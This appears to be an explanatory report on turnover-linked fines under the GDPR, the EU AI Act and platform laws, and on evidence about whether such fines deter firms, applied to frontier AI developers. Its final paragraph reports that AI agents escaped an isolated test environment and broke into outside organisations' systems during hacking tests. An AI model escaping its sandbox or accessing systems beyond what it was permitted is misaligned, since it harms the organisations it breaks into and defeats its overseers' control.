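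The same ruling made fault a condition for any GDPR fine. The regulator must show intent or negligence, although Article 83 does not expressly make this a general condition. The threshold is low, because it is enough that the company could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it realised that it was breaking the GDPR. Its managers need not have known about the conduct.

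*ILVA* (C-383/23), decided in February 2025, concerned a Danish furniture chain that, like Bupa's nursing home company, belonged to a larger group. ILVA had kept data on at least 350,000 former customers. Prosecutors asked for a fine of 1.5 million kroner, taking the group's turnover into account. The trial court looked at ILVA's own turnover and fined it 100,000 kroner. The Court of Justice held that the cap depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking. The fine must still reflect the breach, but whoever sets it must also consider the undertaking's real economic capacity when checking that the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

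A group therefore can't lower the GDPR cap by putting risky work into a small subsidiary. If the £40 million laboratory subsidiary in the earlier English example broke the GDPR's basic principles, the cap would be about £200 million, because its group has a turnover of £5 billion. Based on the subsidiary's turnover alone, the cap would be only the fixed €20 million.

The choice of year also matters for a firm that grows quickly. In EU competition law, the "preceding" financial year is the one before the authority's decision, regardless of when the breach occurred. If the AI Act's caps work the same way, a delay can raise the maximum fine. A developer with a turnover of €5 billion in the year of the breach, doubling every year, would have €20 billion two years later. If the decision came the year after that, a 3% cap would be €600 million instead of €150 million, an increase that far outweighs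 the discount for delay. The regulator would still have to justify such a fine as proportionate to the original breach.

### The AI Act's rules for AI systems

The AI Act has one article on fines for AI systems and another for general-purpose AI models. A system is the product that people use, such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications, and a model is the trained component inside it.

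Article 99 of the AI Act sets three caps on fines relating to AI systems. A firm that engages in a practice the Act bans, such as harmful social scoring or, with narrow exceptions, reading employees' emotions at work, faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The cap is €15 million or 3% for breaching most other duties, including those for high-risk systems and the duty to disclose that a person is dealing with AI. It is €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The higher of the two figures applies, except for small and medium-sized firms, which face the lower one.

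The lowest cap creates a perverse incentive. A firm that has engaged in a banned practice risks a fine of up to 7% of turnover if the authority proves it, and up to another 1% if the authority also proves that the firm misled it. Suppose the firm expects the maximum each time, and that honest answers would certainly expose the practice. Misleading the authority then brings the expected fine below 7% if it reduces the chance of discovery to below seven in eight.

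### Fines on providers of general-purpose models

Article 101 covers the companies that train the models. It gives the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises these companies, the power to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101*, an online copy of the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists four grounds for a fine:

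- The provider broke the relevant provisions of the Act.
- It failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplied information that was incorrect, incomplete or misleading.
- It failed to carry out a measure that the Commission had requested, such as reducing a risk.
- It failed to give the Commission access to a model for evaluation.

Whatever the ground for the fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. If the Court of Justice interprets those words as it did in *Deutsche Wohnen*, a developer couldn't avoid a fine by showing that its board didn't know an evaluation had been skipped. But negligence may be hard to establish where nobody agrees on what a careful evaluation involves. A developer that ran some tests and missed a dangerous capability would argue that it had done what others in the field do.

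All four grounds have the same cap, which mostly removes the perverse incentive in Article 99. A developer that withholds test results faces the same maximum fine as one whose test results prove a breach. It may still prefer to withhold them, since the results could lead the Commission to demand changes to the model.

Article 101 of the AI Act lists far fewer factors for setting the amount of a fine than the GDPR does. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and whether the fine is proportionate and appropriate. It must also consider the provider's commitments to the Commission or under a code of practice, which presumably lowers the fine for a provider that has kept them. The list doesn't include the provider's gain from the breach, its record or its co-operation. The Commission could probably consider the gain as part of "gravity", or because fines must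 be dissuasive, but Article 101 doesn't require it to.

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable models, those with systemic risk, including a duty to evaluate them. A developer that releases such a model without evaluating it faces a fine of up to 3% of turnover, while a firm that uses an AI system to read its office staff's emotions, which the Act bans, faces up to 7%. One possible defence of the higher cap is that the bans are clear, while the duties on models require judgement, and legislators may hesitate to attach the heaviest fines to uncertain standards. But the difference is hard to justify as deterrence. If skipping an evaluation gives a developer a few weeks' lead over a rival, that lead could be worth far more than anything an employer gains from reading its staff's emotions.

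It is also unclear whose turnover counts under Article 101. The caps in Article 99 refer to the turnover of an "undertaking", whereas Article 101 refers to providers and "their" turnover. A developer inside a larger group could argue that only its own sales count, and the facts of *ILVA* show how much this can affect a fine. The Commission would probably reply that a provider is part of an undertaking, as it is under the GDPR. *ILVA* would support that reading, though the GDPR's text points to competition law more explicitly than Article 101 does.

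The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so they may not face these fines for those models until then.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, did not change Article 101. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, shows small changes to Article 99. National penalties must now cover "any infringement" of the Act, rather than just "infringements", the earlier wording reproduced in *Chapter XII* by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The new wording also names administrative fines among the measures that countries can use. The 3% tier now includes more duties between firms in the supply chain, such as the original provider's duty to help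 a company that turns its system into a high-risk one. Small mid-caps, companies just above the limit for medium-sized ones, now get the lower of the two figures in the 3% and 1% tiers, but not for banned practices.

A larger change is that the AI Office is now solely responsible for most AI systems built on a model from the same provider or another company in the same undertaking, such as a developer's own chatbot. For these systems, it can impose the fines in Article 99, and the 3% tier covers a breach of any applicable provision, including those Article 99 does not list. It can also charge the firm for the full cost of investigating a breach. If a firm under investigation offers commitments, the AI Office can make them binding and close the case without a fine.

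A frontier developer that sells its own chatbot therefore has one supervisor but faces two sets of fines. From December 2026, the Omnibus bans generating sexual images of real people without their consent where the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. If the chatbot breaks this ban, the fine is capped at 7% of turnover. The cap is 3% if the developer never tested the underlying model for its ability to help someone make a weapon.

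### Procedure, method and daily penalties

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for fines under Article 101. The Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. The provider can ask to see the Commission's file, but confidential documents go only to outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom it has named in advance. If the Commission then imposes a fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

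The Commission has five years from the breach, or from its end if it continued, to impose a fine. Each step in the investigation, even an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten. The period pauses while a decision is before the Court. These generous limits help the Commission if evidence of a skipped test only comes to light years later.

Neither Article 101 nor the implementing regulation contains a method for setting the amount of a fine. They have no starting points, categories of seriousness or adjustment for size, so a developer can learn little more from them than the cap. The Commission could borrow the EDPB's categories. For a highly serious breach by a developer with a turnover of €5 billion, the starting amount would then be between €30 million and €150 million. Assuming a one-in-four chance of a fine and a three-year delay, the expected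 penalty would be €6 million to €30 million before any adjustments.

In competition cases, the Commission uses its 2006 guidelines, which take up to 30% of the firm's yearly sales of the products concerned and multiply it by the number of years the breach lasted. This works for a cartel, which has usually been selling something for years, but the starting figure would be small for a newly released model with few sales, however dangerous the model was. To avoid this, a method for Article 101 of the AI Act would have to start from the danger or from total turnover.

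Regulators use daily penalties, a separate tool, to make a firm obey an order. A firm can absorb a single fine and carry on, but a daily penalty keeps growing until the firm complies. Article 101 lists what the Commission must consider when fixing "the fine or periodic penalty payment", and the implementing regulation sets time limits for both. But Article 101 only grants a power to impose fines, and the mention of periodic payments looks like a leftover from drafting. The Commission has only the powers that EU law gives it, so a provider would have a strong case against a daily penalty under this article.

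The Omnibus did not fix this, though it did let the AI Office impose daily penalties for the AI systems it supervises, up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. For a developer with a turnover of €5 billion, that is about €685,000 a day, and after a little more than seven months the total would pass the €150 million cap on a single fine under Article 101. The AI Office could use these penalties to make a developer hand over information about its chatbot, but apparently not the test results for the underlying model. For those, the Commission would have to treat the refusal as a new breach and go through the procedure for a second fine. The Commission can also restrict a model or take it off the market, which could cost a developer more than either penalty.

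### The caps compared

Developers can also come under laws written for online platforms. In 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal and harmful content. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* reports that OpenAI, which owns ChatGPT, has until the end of December to meet the extra duties and could face fines of up to 6% of its global revenue. The Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest platforms from abusing their position, allows fines of up to 10%, or 20% for some repeated breaches. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

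The same conduct might break more than one of these laws. The caps don't simply add up, at least between the Digital Services Act and the AI Act's rules for systems, because under the Omnibus the authorities should take account of each other's fines and keep the total proportionate. The cap for failing to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities is among the lowest in the table, at half the cap for failing to remove illegal content.

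| Law | Breach | Percentage cap | Fixed alternative, if higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 83(4) | Organisational duties, such as data security | 2% | €10 million |
| GDPR, Article 83(5) and (6) | Basic principles, people's rights, regulators' orders | 4% | €20 million |
| AI Act, Article 99 | Banned practices | 7% | €35 million |
| AI Act, Article 99 | Most other duties for AI systems | 3% | €15 million |
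| AI Act, Article 99 | Misleading the authorities | 1% | €7.5 million |
| AI Act, Article 101 | Duties of model providers, including those for systemic risk | 3% | €15 million |
| Digital Services Act | Duties of online platforms and search engines | 6% | none |
| Digital Markets Act | Duties of the largest platforms | 10%, or 20% for some repeated breaches | none |
| UK Online Safety Act | Duties of online services to protect users | 10% | £18 million |

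## What turnover-linked fines have amounted to and what they changed

The 2016 guideline raised British safety fines sharply, especially for large firms. The Sentencing Council found that the mean fine on organisations rose from £40,500 in the ten months before the guideline took effect to £221,700 in the ten months after, while the median rose from £12,000 to £60,000.

The Council also looked up the turnover of firms in 290 prosecutions by HSE, the workplace safety regulator. Before the guideline, the median fine hardly varied with size. It was £20,100 for micro and small firms, £20,000 for medium firms and £25,000 for large ones. Afterwards it was £45,200, £100,000 and £370,800. The Council warned that the later cases may have been more serious, and that magistrates had gained the power to impose unlimited fines in March 2015. But neither seems likely to explain why the median rose about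 fifteenfold for large firms and only about doubled for micro and small ones.

### Higher fines, fewer prosecutions

Total fines have followed a different pattern from the average fine. The first two rows below come from HSE's yearly enforcement statistics. The guideline was in force for only the last two months of 2015/16. The third row comes from HSE's annual report for 2024/25. The last is the figure HSE gave for the previous 12 months at its annual meeting in July 2026, according to Gordons' *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026). HSE may not have counted cases in quite the same way throughout.

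| Year | Prosecutions | Total fines | Fines per prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015/16 | 696 | £38.8 million | £56,000 |
| 2017/18 | 493 | £72.6 million | £147,000 |
| 2024/25 | 246 | over £33 million | £134,000 |
| 2025/26 | 250 | £34.5 million | £138,000 |

Fines per prosecution have more than doubled since 2015/16, while the number of prosecutions has fallen by almost two-thirds. In total, British firms now pay slightly less in safety fines than they did in the guideline's first months, even before adjusting for inflation. In the condition for deterrence, $F$ rose and $p$ probably fell, because $p$ would have stayed the same only if breaches had fallen as steeply as prosecutions.

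The largest fines are still small beside the turnover of the largest companies. The training company Skillcast's list, *10 highest UK health and safety fines 2026*, gives £6 million as the highest fine from an HSE prosecution. Cambridgeshire County Council received it in 2025, after three deaths on its guided busway. The rail regulator's prosecution of Transport for London over the 2016 Croydon tram crash, which killed seven people, ended in a £10 million fine in 2023. A Scottish court had fined the gas pipeline company Transco £15 million in 2005, so the guideline has not obviously increased the highest fines, though it did increase the typical fine for an ordinary large firm.

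### European fines on paper and in the bank

DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) counted €7.1 billion in GDPR fines between May 2018 and January 2026, including about €1.2 billion in the latest year. Big technology companies received nine of the ten largest fines. The law firm CMS recorded €6.11 billion up to March 2026, with an average fine of €2.28 million, raised by a few very large fines. Neither count is complete, because some authorities keep their fines confidential.

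Regulators have collected little of this money. Ireland imposed more than half of the total, because many technology companies have their European headquarters there. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Fines* lists €4.04 billion imposed by April 2026 and about €20 million collected. All ten fines above €90 million are under appeal, and the oldest dates from August 2021. The largest fine Ireland has collected is €17 million, from Meta. The organisations that have paid are mostly councils, charities, banks and health bodies.

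Some of the biggest fines outside Ireland have since collapsed or shrunk:

- Luxembourg's fine of €746 million on Amazon, from 2021, was the second largest under the GDPR. In March 2026 a court annulled it and sent the case back to the regulator, as reported in Reuters' *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* (2026).
- Five days later a Rome court annulled Italy's €15 million fine on OpenAI, the only one that any European regulator had imposed over the launch of ChatGPT. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the court had not yet published its reasons and that the regulator could still appeal.
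- Britain's data protection regulator announced in 2019 that it intended to fine British Airways £183 million and the hotel group Marriott £99 million. The final fines, in 2020, were £20 million and £18.4 million.

Amazon's annulled fine and the unpaid Irish ones add up to about €4.8 billion, or two-thirds of DLA Piper's total. Nobody seems to keep a full count of reduced and annulled fines, although DLA Piper notes that companies have won appeals in most of the countries it surveys. If the Irish appeals fail, Meta and TikTok will have to pay. So far, other companies have seen regulators announce very large fines but collect hardly any of them.

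The Commission has issued fewer fines under the newer platform laws. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German news report from 2026, says the Commission had made 20 preliminary findings of a breach under the Digital Services Act but fined only three companies: X (€120 million) and the Chinese marketplaces Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million). The Commission tells critics who call it hesitant that its decisions must survive in court, and that it wants better services rather than penalties for their own sake. Under the Digital Markets Act, it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in 2025. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million in two decisions, one about search results and one about its app store (Xinhua, *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions*, 2026).

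### The largest fines against turnover and cap

The shares in the next table are based on the parent group's revenue in the financial year before the decision. They are approximate because that revenue is converted to euros at average rates. Temu's share uses its parent's 2024 revenue. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is private, so its revenue figure comes from press reports. Alibaba's turnover of €122 billion comes from Startmag's *Why the EU is punishing the Chinese AliExpress with a hefty fine*. X is missing because it publishes no accounts.

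| Company | Law and year | Fine | Group turnover | Share of turnover | Share of cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Android) | EU competition law, 2018 | €4.125 billion after appeal | €98 billion | 4.2% | 42% |
| Meta | GDPR, 2023 | €1.2 billion | €111 billion | 1.1% | 27% |
| Google (search and app store) | Digital Markets Act, 2026 | €890 million in two fines | €355 billion | 0.25% | 1.2% of the two caps |
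| Amazon | GDPR, 2021 | €746 million, since annulled | €338 billion | 0.22% | 5.5% |
| AliExpress (Alibaba) | Digital Services Act, 2026 | €550 million | €122 billion | 0.45% | 7.5% |
| TikTok (ByteDance) | GDPR, 2025 | €530 million | €143 billion | 0.37% | 9% |
| Apple | Digital Markets Act, 2025 | €500 million | €361 billion | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| Meta | Digital Markets Act, 2025 | €200 million | €152 billion | 0.13% | 1.3% |
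| Temu (PDD) | Digital Services Act, 2026 | €200 million | €51 billion | 0.40% | 7% |
| Tesco | English food safety law, 2021 | £7.5 million | £50 billion | 0.015% | no cap |
| Merlin, owner of Alton Towers | English safety law, 2016 | £5 million | £1.28 billion | 0.39% | no cap |

All but two of the European fines in the table are below half a per cent of turnover and below a tenth of the cap. The caps haven't been holding regulators back, so a higher cap would probably change little by itself. If the Commission fined a frontier developer with a turnover of €5 billion at the same shares of the cap as in its platform cases, a breach of the AI Act's duties on models would cost the developer between €2 million and €11 million, which is less than a day's sales.

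The first fines under a new law may also be unusually low. According to Eunews, the Commission counted the relative novelty of the Digital Services Act in AliExpress's favour. A developer fined in the first years of the AI Act could make the same argument.

The Android fine, for restrictions that Google placed on phone makers, shows that a European fine can reach several per cent of turnover. The Commission used its established method for competition cases. The General Court reduced the fine of €4.343 billion by only 5%, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's last appeal on 2 July 2026, after eight years of litigation. So courts can uphold a large fine, at least when the regulator has a settled method and decades of case law behind it.

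### British deaths since 2016

If higher fines made firms more careful, fewer people should be dying at work. In 2025/26, 126 workers were killed at work in Britain, according to Gordons' *HSE publishes annual report on work-related fatal injury statistics* (2026). That was the lowest number since the pandemic years, but HSE counted fewer deaths in 2019/20 and 2021/22, so the title of the British Safety Council's *Britain records lowest ever annual worker fatalities, HSE statistics show* is wrong. The same article reports that deaths among members of the public in work-related incidents rose from 96 to 104 that year.

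The timing of the fall in worker deaths doesn't fit the guideline very well. Deaths had been falling for decades, from 495 in 1981, and then levelled off at roughly 135 to 150 a year between 2012/13 and 2018/19. The guideline came into force in the middle of this plateau, and there was no step down in deaths in 2016. The lower counts came in some years from 2019/20 onwards, when prosecutions and total fines were well below their peak.

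Chance also makes any effect of the guideline hard to detect. When about 140 deaths are expected in a year, the actual number will often differ by a dozen, so a 9% cut, or about 13 deaths, would be easy to miss. Over the same period, people moved out of dangerous industries and machines became safer, which would also have reduced deaths. The guideline applied to every firm in England and Wales from the same day, so there was no unaffected group there to compare them with. Scottish courts are not bound by it, but too few workers die in Scotland each year for a useful comparison.

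For the same reasons, the plateau doesn't show that the guideline failed, since deaths might have risen without it. Finding out whether enforcement changes conduct requires comparing firms that faced it with similar firms that did not.

### Inspections with and without a penalty

California's workplace safety regulator chose some workplaces in high-hazard industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 matched workplaces that had been eligible but were not picked. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no sign that the inspected firms lost sales or jobs, or were more likely to close.

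This is probably the best evidence that enforcement makes workplaces safer, because the lottery rules out the usual objection that inspectors visit firms already in trouble, whose records would tend to improve anyway. But an inspector points out hazards, orders repairs, and may impose a penalty and come back to check, and we can't tell how much of the 9.4% is due to each.

Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012) tried to separate the effect of penalties from that of inspections in *A New Estimate of the Impact of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injury Rates, 1998–2005*, a study of manufacturers in Pennsylvania. OSHA is the American federal workplace safety regulator. Inspections that led to a penalty reduced injuries by 19% to 24% a year over the following two years, while those without a penalty had no detectable effect. At workplaces with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees, inspections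 had no detectable effect whether or not they led to a penalty.

The penalty cannot account for all of the difference between the two kinds of inspection, because inspectors penalise firms when they find serious violations, and those firms have more to put right than clean ones. The penalties were also small, typically thousands of dollars, and few manufacturers would reorganise a production line to avoid another fine of that size. A penalty may work mainly because it shows senior managers that something is wrong and that an official has noticed.

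A wider review, *What Works? A Systematic Review of Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), supports the idea that fines need to be combined with other measures. It pooled the results of 58 studies of how laws, punishments, inspections and other regulatory measures affect offending by companies and their staff. Single measures, including punishment, mostly had small or unreliable effects. Deterrence was most consistent in studies where firms faced several measures at once, and regular inspection combined with advice and education looked promising. The studies differed widely in quality and in the offences they covered, and few were experiments. The weak average effect of punishment could mean that fines don't deter, or that the fines studied were too small and too rare to do so.

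In 2024/25 Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) issued more than 4,400 notices, about 1,200 of which prohibited dangerous work, and completed 246 prosecutions. That is about 18 notices for every completed prosecution, so any improvement in firms' conduct might be due more to the notices than to the fines.

### Publicity and the share price

A fine also makes it public that the firm broke the law. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) measured the effect of this publicity separately from that of the fine. From 2009 OSHA issued a press release when the penalties from an inspection passed a cut-off, usually $40,000. Firms just above and just below the cut-off had committed similar violations and faced similar penalties, but only those above it appeared in the local news. Later inspections of other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres found 73% fewer violations where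 there had been a press release.

He calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. Employers seem to have improved to avoid trouble with their own workers, who might otherwise have complained, organised or left. A press release costs almost nothing, but this effect depends on the regulator being free to publish. DLA Piper notes that professional secrecy prevented Luxembourg's data protection regulator from releasing the details of its Amazon decision.

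Publicity about a fine can also lower a listed company's share price. Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms*, compared companies' share prices after about two dozen fine announcements with the prices predicted from each company's usual relationship to the market. On average the shares lost about 1% in the three days after the announcement, and the lost market value was usually far larger than the fine. With so few announcements and such a short window, unrelated bad news at a couple of companies could account for much of the average.

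Research on other kinds of misconduct suggests that how much market value a firm loses beyond its fine depends on whom it harmed. Customers stop trusting a firm that cheats them, but they will often keep buying from one that harms somebody else. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied penalties on listed British firms for breaking financial rules. When a firm had wronged its customers or investors, its market value fell by the amount of the fine plus nearly nine times that amount. When it had wronged outsiders, there was no such additional loss. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found something similar for pollution in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. American firms that broke environmental law lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties.

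Investors may also have priced in a fine long before it is announced, or feared a larger one. Facebook's shares rose when news broke in July 2019 that the US Federal Trade Commission would fine the company $5 billion over privacy, about 9% of its previous year's revenue.

### When a fine becomes a price

*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) showed that a fine can make conduct worse, in an experiment with ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., but some came late, which kept a teacher waiting. The researchers counted late parents for four weeks. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for each child collected ten or more minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

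The number of late parents at the six centres rose over the next few weeks until it had almost doubled. It stayed at that level after the centres abolished the fine in the seventeenth week. At the centres without a fine, it hardly changed. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they shouldn't abuse, and that the fine turned it into a service with a price. That price was low compared with a babysitter, who cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

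"A Fine Is a Price" also offers an explanation that depends less on morals. The contract with parents had no rule about lateness, so parents didn't know what would happen if they were often late. When the day-care centres introduced a 10-shekel fine, parents learned that they faced nothing worse. This would explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, since parents still knew that. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

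The result may not apply to every fine. It comes from ten centres in one city, observed for twenty weeks. The fine was tiny, and Gneezy and Rustichini's other paper from the same year, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, suggests that size matters. People in its experiments worked less hard for a very small payment than for none, but harder for a larger one. *The Impact of Personal Experience on Behavior* (Haselhuhn, Pope and colleagues, 2012) found the opposite of the Haifa effect at a video-rental business. Customers who had paid a late fee were more punctual afterwards, and more so after a large fee, although the effect faded quickly.

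A day-care centre's late fee also carries no official blame. Robert Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) defines a price as what someone pays for permission to do something, and a sanction as a punishment for doing what is forbidden. A criminal conviction is a sanction. An administrative fine that a company expects, sets money aside for and pays without changing anything comes close to a price. A developer with a turnover of €5 billion can work out from the AI Act that the highest price of releasing an untested model is €150 million. Engineers who would have refused to break a safety rule might find it harder to argue once a colleague has put a figure on the breach. Nobody has tested whether this happens inside companies.

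### What companies did after European fines

The GDPR changed websites' conduct before any large fine, though most of the change was brief. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services, used by more than 27,000 popular websites. Use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15% in the week after the law took effect in May 2018. By the end of that year the overall fall had disappeared, and use remained lower only for advertising suppliers, the category regulators were examining most closely. The legal maximum fine was the same for every category, so attention from regulators seems to have mattered more than the size of the possible fine.

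The evidence on individual fines comes from cases, and in some of them the company complied. At the end of 2021 the French regulator fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million under its cookie rules, because their banners made it harder to refuse tracking than to accept it. It gave them three months to make refusing as easy as accepting, a specific and visible change, with a penalty of €100,000 for every further day. Google announced a "reject all" button in April 2022, first in France and then across Europe.

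Meta's response to another fine was more evasive. The Irish regulator fined it €390 million at the end of 2022 for claiming that its contract with users was a sufficient legal basis for personalised advertising. In April 2023 Meta switched the legal basis to its own "legitimate interests". Norway's regulator then banned the practice and fined Meta a million kroner a day, and in October the European Data Protection Board extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area. Meta began asking users either to consent or to pay for a version without advertisements, and in 2025 the Commission fined it €200 million over that choice. The advertising continued throughout, and Meta has not yet paid the €390 million.

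The record fine of €1.2 billion didn't stop the conduct it punished either. The Irish regulator ordered Meta to suspend its transfers of personal data to the United States within five months, but the EU approved a new legal framework for such transfers before the deadline, and the transfers continued lawfully.

Meta's nine Irish fines, worth €2.85 billion in total, are weak evidence that the company ignores fines. Irish investigations are slow, and the reference numbers on the regulator's list suggest that several of the later fines came from inquiries opened in 2018. Meta's conduct in those cases came before the first fine, so it could hardly have been a response to being fined.

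Several of the clearest changes came without a fine or before one. After a preliminary finding in October 2025, Meta promised to let users report illegal content in two clicks instead of the usual 11 to 20, and the Commission agreed to close the case once Meta has done so, according to *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*, from the German press agency DPA. Google began to change its search results before its 2026 fine, and IO+'s *Google ordered to pay €890M in EU antitrust ruling* (2026) reports that the Commission saw "substantial progress". Both companies were facing a possible fine at the time, which in Meta's case could have exceeded €12 billion. The threat of a fine can therefore work without being carried out, provided the firm believes it. But the concessions were also fairly cheap compared with a long legal fight.

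AI companies have responded in much the same way. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, when the Italian regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check within weeks. The €15 million fine came more than a year later, and the Rome court has since annulled it. In 2024 the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train models on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed nearly a year later with better notices and an easier way to object. The regulator also asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

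In each of these AI cases the regulator threatened the product or the training run, and the company moved quickly. The threat worked partly because the breach was visible: anyone could see that ChatGPT had no age check, and Meta had announced its training plans. It is too early to judge the platform fines of 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures leave users at risk* reports that AliExpress has until 20 October 2026 to submit a plan for dealing with illegal products. It could face daily penalties if it doesn't comply.

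### From factories to a handful of AI developers

The factory studies are the most rigorous, but they apply least well to AI developers. A factory inspector can recognise a missing machine guard and knows how to fix it, often better than the manager does. At a frontier developer, the company's own researchers know far more than any visiting official, and many of the dangers have no settled remedy. The Pennsylvania study found no effect at workplaces with more than 250 employees, which suggests that penalties may work less well on larger organisations. The American penalties were also too small for the results to show much about fines of hundreds of millions.

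Deterrence research relies on samples of hundreds or thousands of firms, some punished and some not. There are fewer than a dozen frontier developers, and they all watch one another, so no study could separate the effect of a fine from everything else that happened to the industry that year. Evidence about them will have to come from individual cases, which leave a lot of room for argument.

Johnson's result on publicity could partly carry over to AI. The employers he studied feared their workers' reaction, and frontier developers depend on a small number of researchers whom rivals would gladly hire. A detailed public finding that a company had skipped a safety test might worry those researchers more than the fine would worry its finance staff. But Johnson measured the effect on neighbouring firms that could fix ordinary hazards cheaply, and an AI developer would lose more by running a test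 that let a rival get ahead.

Falls in share price seem less likely to deter AI developers. A developer whose shares aren't publicly traded has no share price to fall, and an accident with a model could harm people who have never bought anything from the company. Armour and his colleagues found that reputational losses disappear when the harm falls on such people. Nobody has studied harm on the scale that people fear from AI, though, and an accident that frightened customers or governments badly enough might still lower a listed developer's share price.

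Data protection is the closest match, with the same kind of fine, based on a group's worldwide turnover, and many of the same companies. Its record suggests that a large fine on a frontier developer would be a small fraction of the cap, and that the company would appeal and keep its money for years in the meantime. It also suggests that regulators can get quick changes when they ask for something specific and can stop a product until they get it. The changes they got this way were mostly notices, buttons, opt-outs and a delay, all of which an outsider can check. But the work that matters most for frontier safety, such as testing a model thoroughly before using it inside the company, is expensive and happens out of sight.

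## How likely and how quick a penalty is for an AI developer

When a breach is hidden, the condition for deterrence depends on $p$, the chance that the developer ever pays a fine, and $d$, the discount for the delay before it pays. There are no past fines under the AI Act's rules for models from which to estimate either. The European Commission gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August 2026 and had fined none by early December. Any estimate has to be based on the steps a case would go through between breach and payment, and on what the Commission has done so far.

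### From breach to payment

A developer that breaks the Act pays only if five things happen. The breach comes to the attention of the AI Office. The Office obtains evidence. The Commission shows intent or negligence, then chooses to fine the developer when it could settle for promises. Finally, the courts uphold the fine. If each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, then

$$p = p_{\text{notice}} \times p_{\text{evidence}} \times p_{\text{fault}} \times p_{\text{decision}} \times p_{\text{upheld}}$$

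The overall chance of a penalty can be small even when each step towards it is more likely than not. If the chances of the steps were 60%, 80%, 70%, 70% and 85%, the overall chance would be their product, 20%. These figures are invented, and probably generous to the regulator.

A fine of 3% of turnover, the cap for model providers, is then an expected penalty of 0.6% of turnover for a developer considering a breach. If the developer pays three years later and could earn 15% a year on the money in the meantime, $d$ is 0.66 and the expected penalty falls to about 0.4%. For a turnover of €5 billion, that is €20 million, or a day and a half of sales. These figures also assume that the Commission imposes the maximum fine. At a tenth of the cap, which is more than most European platform fines have reached, the expected penalty is €2 million.

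Improving the least likely step raises $p$ the most. If the chance of noticing the breach rose from 60% to 90%, $p$ would rise to 30%, whereas winning every appeal would raise it only to 23.5%.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. A legal note on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that must be too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

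Mondaq describes two sets of questions from the Commission. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission skipped some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. The Commission confirmed contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic about the cybersecurity risks of their models, but *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, a Ukrainian news report, notes that it would not say whether either company had received questions.

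In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during similar tests. These incidents gave the AI Office reason to question both companies, which voluntarily gave it documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

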